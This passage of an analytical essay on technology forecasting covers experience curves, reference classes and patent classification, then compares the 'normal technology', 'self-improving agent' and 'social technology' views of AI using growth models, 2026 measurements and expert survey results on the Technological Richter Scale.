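The laws have different implications for policy. If Wright's law holds for solar panels, a government that buys more of them will make later ones cheaper, whereas under Moore's law it could wait and get the same reduction. Past data seldom show which law holds, because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose cumulative production doubles every two years and cost falls by 10 percent a year. After two years, the cost is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent of what it was, so the same record fits Wright's law with a learning rate of 19 percent.

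In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and several others on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. They fitted each law to the data up to some past year, forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with what happened, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

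Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws used to make the forecasts. Forecasts further into the future also had larger errors. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

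Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, so that a shock in one year permanently shifts the path. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, her average squared error should grow in proportion to:

τ + τ²/m

The τ term represents new shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and τ²/m represents the error in the estimated trend. With five yearly changes, their sum rises from 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead to 100 for a forecast twenty years ahead, so the typical error becomes about nine times as large. With 33 yearly changes, the typical error becomes less than six times as large.

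In 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, forecast errors grew at about the rate a simple formula predicted, but they were larger than it implied because good and bad years tend to come in runs. For forecasts more than eleven years ahead, there was some evidence that costs had fallen more slowly than forecast. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes the opposite result in a comparison of six energy technologies, where costs fell faster than both experts and statistical models expected. A forecaster correcting for past errors would therefore adjust her forecast in opposite directions depending on which set of technologies she used as her class.

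These hindcasts estimated each technology's trend from its own past costs and used the other technologies mainly to judge how reliable the forecast was. A new technology has no past costs, so the forecaster must also borrow the trend from a class of other technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, costs fell by about 30 to 44 percent a year for the four kinds of computer and electronic hardware, and by 1 to 11 percent for the chemicals that got cheaper. After ten years, a product would cost 3 percent of its original price at the slowest hardware rate and 30 percent at the fastest chemical rate.

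### Solar panels and nuclear plants

Solar panels and nuclear power started at about the same time. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, on the satellite Vanguard I. In 2013 dollars, the price of a solar panel fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of American nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled over the same period. For several decades, forecasts of that cost were too low by a factor of about three.

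A forecaster in 1960 who put solar panels and nuclear plants in a class of "new ways to make electricity" would have expected similar trends for both. Malhotra and Schmidt's *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020) proposes classes that would have separated them, based on how complex an energy technology's design is and how much makers have to customise each unit. A solar panel has a simple design, and a factory can make millions of identical ones, which gives engineers many chances to correct mistakes. A nuclear plant has a huge number of interacting parts, and builders have to adapt it to its site and to local rules. They may also wait years to apply what they learned from the last plant.

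Suppose a unit of some new energy technology costs 100 dollars today. A forecaster who classes it with simple, standardised products might choose a learning rate of 20 percent. If she classes it with complex, customised ones, she might choose 5 percent. (Both rates are invented.) After five doublings, total production is 32 times as large, and the costs are:

100 × 0.8⁵ = 33 dollars

100 × 0.95⁵ = 77 dollars

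If a technology costs 100 dollars and its cost rises by 10 percent each time the number built doubles, it would cost 161 dollars after five doublings. The class also affects how long the five doublings take, because a factory can make 32 times as many panels much sooner than a country can build 32 times as many reactors.

The weakness of this classification is that its creators already knew how solar and nuclear costs had turned out. Small modular reactors, which companies hope to build in factories, should provide a fairer test. Factory production would make them more like solar panels, but they are still nuclear reactors with complex designs. Some of the rise in nuclear power's costs may also have paid for a safer product, since, as Farmer and Lafond point out, making electricity cleaner and safer costs money.

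The choice of class can affect very large sums. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) predicts the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen), using methods back-tested on more than 50 technologies. The forecasts depend on how much of each technology people build. Way and colleagues concluded that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing with fossil fuels, even before counting climate benefits. In a 2021 working paper, they found that a transition driven by nuclear power would be far more expensive. Someone who thinks factory-built reactors belong in a different class from past ones could accept the method and still reject that comparison.

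### Classes that change after the forecast

Forecasters can try to avoid disputes over which class to use by adopting an official classification. Patent offices sort inventions by technology, and researchers have used their classes in forecasts. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), for example, draws on work by Benson and Magee, who measured rates of improvement in 28 areas of technology and developed a way to match patents to such areas. The paper uses patents to estimate how fast hybrid corn should have improved and compares the estimate with the observed rate.

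Patent offices keep changing their classes. *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system* (Lafond and Kim, 2018) found that 40 percent of the patents granted in 1976 had since moved to a different main class. Officials had created, split, merged and abolished classes as technology changed. They had also changed their minds about what makes two inventions similar. In the nineteenth century, they sorted inventions by industry, so a device for cooling beer and one for cooling milk belonged to different classes. Later officials sorted by function and put both under "heat exchange".

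Nanotechnology became a patent class in October 2004, and officials then applied it to older patents, the earliest from 1975. Researchers can therefore use the revised records to plot the growth of nanotechnology patents from 1975, although a forecaster in 1980 could not have looked up the class. Testing a forecasting method on that series relies on hindsight, because nobody at the time knew that these scattered inventions would later be classed together.

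Revisions to patent classes can change the apparent history of innovation. If researchers sort past patents into today's classes, most classes seem to have appeared in the nineteenth century, with progressively fewer new ones afterwards. Lafond and Kim counted the classes that existed in each period and found that the patent office had added about two and a half a year at a fairly steady rate, at least until the most recent years. Patents in computing and electronics often moved to a different broad field, but drug patents seldom did. Forecasters therefore probably have more reason to distrust official classes for computing than for medicines.

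Some changes to patent classes may be predictable. Lafond and Kim cite researchers who claim that the 1997 class for fabrics could have been predicted from citations between patents. But the US patent office has since replaced its whole classification system with one it shares with other countries, so a forecast based on the old classes would now be difficult to score.

### Technologies missing from the records

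Forecasters can learn little from the cost studies about technologies that failed early. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they had at least ten consecutive years of data on its cost and production, so a product that its makers abandoned after four years could not qualify. A forecaster who takes a learning rate from such a database is assuming that her technology will last long enough to have a learning rate.

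Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because the data did not show statistically significant improvement. This was reasonable for a study of how predictable improvement is, but they used each technology's full record to decide which ones to keep. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known that nuclear power would be excluded. The study's error estimates therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving, and someone forecasting a new technology also has to allow for the chance that it will not improve.

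Technologies that change from one kind of thing into another are also likely to be missing from the data. Nagy and colleagues required each technology to keep the same functional unit, such as a kilowatt-hour or a tonne, so that they could compare its cost from year to year. Radio would have been difficult to include because its unit might have changed from a message sent to a ship to a receiver in a living room.

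## What different classifications of AI predict

The studies of technology costs needed a unit that stayed the same from year to year, and AI has no obvious one. Language models completed paragraphs in 2020 and answered questions in 2023, and in 2026 programmers give them jobs that would take a person a day. Forecasters therefore reason mostly from an account of how AI improves and spreads, and that account depends on the category they put AI in. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change. The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, thinks AI will probably transform the world within about ten years. Farrell and his co-author Cosma Shalizi think nobody can predict which course AI will take.

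### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the stages by which AI comes to affect the economy. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Firms build products with it, and people and organisations decide whether to use them. Diffusion, the spread of the technology into actual use, follows and can require new workplaces, laws and habits. They argue that every stage has a speed limit, so even a sudden advance in methods would take decades to transform the economy.

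AI products take time to develop because many of them have to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through feedback, as better cars can drive in more conditions and collect better data. But this process has taken more than two decades because developers could not safely speed it up by putting thousands of cars that drove badly on the road. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan applies this to AI in general. He thinks AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows product improvement.

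Adoption figures can make a technology look more widespread than it is. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming workers were 25 percent more productive during those hours.

AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most use statistical methods that are decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

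"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electrification of factories as its main precedent. Electrification took about forty years to raise measured productivity. Owners had to rebuild their factories, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained them. The comparison is convincing for the reorganisation of whole firms, but less so for office work, where it probably overstates the delay. A factory owner had to replace expensive machinery, while an accountant can open a chatbot in a minute.

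O'Reilly reports that Narayanan cites the low use of ChatGPT's more capable reasoning models as a recent example of slow diffusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that fewer than 1 percent of free users and fewer than 7 percent of paying users chose these models on a given day. But he also said that the shares rose to 7 and 24 percent within days of GPT-5's release in August 2025, because ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. Habits that look like a lasting obstacle to adoption can disappear when a firm redesigns its product.

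Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over more of AI research gradually, but their forecast doesn't depend on this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and still would if AI began to improve itself. Rapid progress in methods is therefore weak evidence against their view.

### AI as a self-improving agent

In the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. A laboratory uses its best model to find better training methods, trains a better model with them, and gives the next round of research to that model. If each round takes less time than the last, progress accelerates. In 2025, the group expected such a loop to begin within two to ten years.

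*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year. These figures have the same weakness as the 40 percent figure for American adults, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT one question a month may count as a user.

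The group has a better argument about who needs to adopt AI. In its scenario, the adopters who matter most are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Self-improvement can begin with the laboratories alone, because they face little regulation, know how to use their own models, and can start as soon as a model is ready. A forecaster could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and still expect AI research to accelerate. To expect a transformed economy soon afterwards, she would also have to accept that superintelligent AI could overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

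The AI Futures Project also rejects the idea that learning from the real world must be slow. It argues that a car that needs two decades to learn to drive must be learning inefficiently, since some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, and that future systems may need far less data. This is a fair objection to treating today's pace as fixed. But a teenager starts with years of experience of the physical world, and learning a skill is only part of what takes time. Even if a car learned to drive in twenty hours, somebody would still have to show that it was safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers.

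Neither side expects a sudden jump. The AI Futures Project compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The two sides disagree about how fast progress will be and whether anything outside the laboratory will slow it.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan explained in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the argument about slow diffusion supports their forecast of slow changes in the labour market but not their views on misuse. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm, so the danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

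### AI as a social technology

Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) develops the view that Farrell and colleagues proposed in 2025. It compares AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which all help large societies process information. Each reduces a complicated world to a summary that people can act on. A price summarises a great deal about a product's supply and demand, a census category summarises a household, and a large language model summarises an enormous body of text. Farrell and Shalizi call these summaries coarse-grainings, and ask what information each one loses and who gains power from it.

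One of their examples comes from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The grades made a national market possible. They also let grain elevator owners mix poor grain with just enough good grain to qualify for a better grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold them the grain.

Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to produce similar conflicts inside governments. Chinese officials already distort the economic statistics their superiors use to judge them. Leaders may hope that AI will show them what their subordinates are doing, but if they rely on a language model's reports, officials can shape the documents the model uses. Farrell and Shalizi say that who wins will depend on details of the technology and on how people respond to it.

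This classification yields conditional predictions instead of a trajectory. Training models to do well on average tends to make them worse in rare situations, so Farrell and Shalizi expect trouble with unusual cases and with people who seldom appear in the training data. They also expect power to be less centralised if small, cheap models can do most of the work of large ones. They don't predict a growth rate, and their view is compatible with many different rates, since markets and bureaucracies accompanied the Industrial Revolution.

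The social-technology view conflicts with the AI Futures Project's on one point. Farrell and Shalizi think that seeing large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error, and cite research suggesting that models become less coherent as they reason for longer. Evidence that AI systems can reliably pursue long projects would count against their view.

### Growth models and the categories behind them

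Economists have used growth models to estimate how much AI will add to output, and the older models show how much the answer depends on the category. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu treated AI as a tool that makes some existing tasks cheaper. The gain in productivity is then roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average saving. He estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, and that each would become about 14.4 percent cheaper:

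0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

This is a gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Acemoglu thought even that was probably too high, because the early experiments had studied tasks that were easy for AI. His inputs are now old, and better systems would justify larger ones. If, hypothetically, AI affected half of all tasks and made them 40 percent cheaper, the formula would give a gain of 20 percent. That would still be a one-time gain, because the formula doesn't account for cheaper tasks speeding up invention.

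In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, asked whether the world economy might grow by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times its recent rate, if AI could replace people at every task. In a standard growth model, doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 26 percent, because the number of workers stays the same. If machines can do all the work, doubling them also doubles the workforce, so output doubles. Some of that output pays for more machines and research, which raise output again.

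Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to this argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence in it was not justified. Much depends on whether AI can do every task or only most of them. If 10 percent of the work is essential and people must still do it at their old speed, production can become at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly.

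These models are compatible because Acemoglu's describes AI that makes some tasks cheaper, while Davidson's describes AI that performs all tasks. Using the mixture formula, economists could agree on P(outcome | category) for both kinds of AI and still disagree about growth because they disagree about P(category).

### Whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration

More recent models examine the period before full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", one that would continue even if the number of researchers and the amount of training computation stopped growing. It focuses on algorithmic efficiency, which triples when a laboratory can train an equally capable model with a third of the computation.

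Greater efficiency produces more capable models, which help researchers to find further improvements. But those improvements may also become harder to find. Progress accelerates on its own if:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each term measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research inputs, such as staff and computation for experiments. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks, and find that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 7 points are enough to triple research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15 percent.

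Nobody has measured that effect directly, so this estimate is rough. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, this is a gain of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

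They consider the fourfold figure very likely to be too high, which supports their conclusion. But their estimate of efficiency growth comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. They also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages are included. If their other inputs stay the same, tenfold growth would lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, and 9 percent would exceed it. The lowest estimate they cite, 1.5-fold growth for small models, would raise the threshold to about 42 percent. Research inputs may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether the loop has started.

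Even a self-sustaining loop could stop early. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost 50 dollars each, and AI can improve only one. Making that process free halves the total cost, but progress then stalls until AI can improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI could advance quickly at "narrow" tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code or proving theorems, but more slowly at the "broad" tasks that make up most of the economy. In that case, the AI Futures Project could be right about research while Narayanan and Kapoor were right about productivity.

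*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which a laboratory's progress can become self-amplifying before anyone can see it accelerate. Progress can also be rapid without being self-amplifying, for example because researchers started out highly productive. If laboratories share their improvements, the industry as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single laboratory is. A graph of rising capabilities may therefore show little about which kind of technology AI is.

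### Timelines from past attempts

A forecaster who distrusts all these mechanisms can ask how often comparable efforts succeed. Davidson took this approach in his *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021). He treated every year since 1956, when AI became a research field, as an attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. If p is the chance that someone would have given the first attempt, and n is the number of failures since, the chance of success in the next year is:

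P(success) = 1 / (n + 1/p)

The simplest choice for p is one half, which gives Laplace's rule of succession. But that rule would have meant a 91 percent chance of AGI within the first ten years, which is far too high for such an ambitious goal. Davidson therefore looked for a better value in several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, notable mathematical conjectures, and technologies that transformed work and society. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 near the middle.

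By the end of 2020, researchers had failed for 64 years. The table applies the formula to the following 16 years.

| First-year chance | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

Davidson's range for the first-year chance thus changes the forecast by a factor of six. He also tried counting attempts by the amount of research or computation instead of by years. Both were growing quickly, so this method put more attempts in the near future and raised his central estimate to about 8 percent. It also classifies AGI as something that arrives through effort and not simply with time.

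The method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. It would count the years that produced GPT-4 and its successors only as more years of failure, so its estimates are what a cautious outsider might have believed before looking at the evidence, not a current forecast.

### Predictions beside the 2026 figures

Several measurements from 2026 are relevant to these classifications. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

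METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon was about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that has to be right.

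Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

The predictions in the table are partly inferences, because none of the three camps gave figures for every measure.

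| Measure | Normal technology | Self-improving agent | Social technology | 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Takes decades; slowest where errors are dangerous | Gradual in most firms at first; fast in laboratories and government | Depends on how institutions respond | 22% of US firms, up from 18% |
| Productivity | Rises gradually as firms reorganise | Rises slowly, then very quickly | No single forecast; some groups gain at others' expense | No effect yet, according to nine in ten executives |
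| AI research | AI gradually does more of it | Accelerates sharply once AI does it all | No forecast | Claude leads 26% at Anthropic; no sustained doubling of pace |
| Autonomous tasks | Reliable only after long practical experience | Grow until AI can run whole research projects | Long reasoning tends to become incoherent | At least 16 hours, at a 50% success rate |

### Which observations separate the categories

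In November 2025, the two main camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, and the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who brought the two sides together. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The five from the two camps all expected AI to spread gradually until somebody built "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt and work at least as well as the best people, and more cheaply.

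Slow adoption is weak evidence for classifying AI as a normal technology rather than a self-improving one. Thompson points out that employment and wages are still rising even for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate. This fits the normal-technology view, but the AI Futures Project would have expected much the same at this stage. Suppose a forecaster gives the normal category 70 percent and the self-improving one 30 percent, and thinks today's slow adoption had a 90 percent chance under the first and an 80 percent chance under the second. After taking slow adoption into account, she should change her weights only to about 72 and 28 percent.

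High benchmark scores don't help decide between the camps either, because all five thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The best AI score was about 0.5 percent when the test appeared in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard setup. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that benchmarks are a poor guide to how easily AI can do a real job.

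Some of the shared predictions now look too cautious. The joint statement described AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that could not work on its own for long. METR's results count against this, and so does a Google demonstration that Kapoor and Narayanan discussed in May 2026. Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code, but they acknowledged growing evidence that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods.

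The five also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many have proofs that a computer can check, though the company warned that the others might contain errors. The release makes the prediction doubtful for mathematics, but it also fits the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, so it is weaker evidence about messier sciences.

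Narayanan and Kapoor's more distinctive prediction was that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This is evidence against a general human-level limit on persuasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already excluded donations from their prediction because people often give to charity willingly. A fair test would need a request that people have good reason to refuse.

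A general-purpose assistant would be another useful test. According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general one worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. His theory predicts that developers will have to overcome the practical difficulties of each application separately, and such an assistant would show that they didn't have to. The lack of such an assistant would be less informative, because the AI Futures Project's members said they would not be very surprised if AI could not reliably book a flight in 2029.

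The most important test is whether AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for external limits would look much stronger if AI systems did nearly all the research and progress stayed at its old pace, and weaker if progress accelerated while staff and computation stayed constant. They acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's figures fall between these cases, and acceleration may begin before it is visible. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computation, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders could use those figures to estimate the strength of the feedback loop without waiting for its effects.

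## What expert surveys say about the kind of technology AI will be

Until laboratories publish such figures, forecasters will weight the categories mostly by judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on extinction risk, now regularly surveys a standing panel for such judgements. One question asks panelists to compare AI's impact with that of earlier technologies, which is the closest the surveys come to asking what kind of technology AI is.

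### The panel and the scale

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert panel and its first three surveys. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The surveys also cover 60 "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting geopolitical events, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Narayanan, who classes AI as a normal technology, is a co-author.

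People who agree to join a panel may differ from those who decline. Of the experts who answered, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on risks from AI, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Only 8 percent of those who answered were employees of leading AI laboratories, compared with 18 percent of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, the overall results hardly changed.

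The comparison with earlier technologies uses the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents several times the impact of the one below. Panelists estimated the probability that AI's net impact on society would be at each level, from 5 to 10, by the end of 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average answers from April and May 2026. The figures for levels 5 to 7 are 100 percent minus the sum of the others.

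| Level | Silver's name | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Technology of the month, year or decade | A leading brand of windscreen wiper (5), the video cassette recorder (6), credit cards (7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

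### What changed in nine months

The panel had first answered this question in the summer of 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Although the averages changed little, some individuals changed their forecasts more. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one, which is a big revision on a logarithmic scale. Revisions in both directions suggest that some of the movement was noise, since someone without a firm view may give a different answer nine months later.

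The share of experts whose most likely level was "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent, while the average level rose by 0.2. A small change in an expert's probabilities can change which level is most likely, so the rise in the share can make the shift in opinion seem larger than it was. For example, an expert who gave 36 percent to level 7 and 34 percent to level 8 would change their most likely level just by swapping those two figures.

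The most likely level is also a poor guide to what the experts expect. Just over half of them thought level 8, a technology like electricity, was the most likely, but on average the experts gave it a probability of only 35 percent. A government that prepared only for level 8 would be preparing for an outcome that the experts, on average, thought less likely than not.

Averaging the levels has a different problem, because it understates the importance of the highest ones. Suppose each level has exactly ten times the impact of the one below, and count the impact of a level 8 technology as 1. The experts' expected impact is then:

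0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 ≈ 13.8

The total probability-weighted impact is higher than the impact of a level 9 technology, although the average level is about 8. Level 10 contributes about 80 percent of the total with only 11 percent of the probability, while levels 5 to 7 add almost nothing. Nobody can really measure agriculture's impact in units of electricity, but the calculation shows why a planner should look at the whole distribution.

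### Disagreement between experts and doubt within each one

An average of 35 percent for level 8 could come from experts who are all unsure, or from experts who are each certain of a different level. Murphy and colleagues separated individual uncertainty from disagreement among experts on questions where each expert gave a low, middle and high estimate, such as what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. They fitted a probability distribution to each expert's estimates, averaged the distributions, and split the variance as in a mixture forecast, with experts in place of categories.

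Suppose one expert expects 20 percent of working hours and another expects 40 percent, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within experts is 10², or 100. Each expert's estimate is 10 points from the overall mean of 30, so the variance between experts is also 100, and the experts' own doubt and their disagreement contribute equally to the total variance.

The real figures were close to this. Across all questions of this type, uncertainty within experts accounted for 49 percent of the variation and disagreement between them for 51 percent. The Richter question was apparently left out because it asked for probabilities, not quantities. A minister who consults one expert, even one who is frank about her doubts, will typically see only about half of the variation. If the experts all came to agree on a central estimate but stayed as unsure as before, the half that comes from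 uncertainty within experts would remain.

The experts' professions explain little of the disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups. Individual experts' written comments suggest that they interpret the same events differently. One thought that nothing since the release of ChatGPT justified expecting rapid progress over the next five years, while another called the progress of the last three years "qualitatively immense". Experts who put AI in different categories might well disagree in this way, but the comments do not show which category either expert had in mind.

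### Size, speed and kind

Silver's scale ranks technologies by the size of their impact, so technologies of different kinds can share a level. Murphy and colleagues mention the printing press alongside the Industrial Revolution as a technology of the millennium, which is level 9. Someone who compares AI to the printing press and someone who expects it to automate most work could therefore both choose that level.

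Suppose one expert is certain that AI is a normal general-purpose technology, and gives it a 60 percent chance of reaching level 8 and a 40 percent chance of reaching level 9. Another sees a 60 percent chance that AI is a normal technology, which would reach level 8, and a 40 percent chance that it is a self-improving one, which would reach level 9. Both would answer the Richter question identically. But evidence that AI had begun to improve itself would change the second expert's forecast much more than the first's, and the two might want different laws.

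The panel's forecasts of AGI suggest that high levels on the scale include more than one kind of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a very good professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast was an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median chance of this happening by 2039, if it happened at all, was 25 percent. Multiplying the two gives about 20 percent, but the experts gave levels 9 and 10 an average probability of 35 percent by 2040. The comparison is rough because it sets medians beside an average, but some experts apparently think AI could matter as much as agriculture without becoming AGI.

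The 2040 deadline also mixes the size of AI's impact with its speed. Electricity took about forty years to raise factory productivity, so a panel that judged its impact in 1900 might not have put it at level 8. An expert who expects AI to spread as electricity did could therefore choose level 7 for 2040, because that is only 18 years after the release of ChatGPT.

A level also doesn't show whether the impact will be good or bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's next survey, which covered cybercrime, democratic backsliding and the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population. Answers to such questions could help distinguish people who think of AI as a weapon from people who think of it as a very useful product, even if both choose level 8.

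Nobody will score the Richter forecasts for accuracy because the institute considers the question "inherently subjective". It offered prizes for well-explained answers instead.

### The error in reporting the scenario question

The institute's attempt to make another broad question scorable led to a mistake in its report. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI could write a prize-winning novel and complete years of research in days, weeks or months. The first version of the report said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of this scenario. But the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

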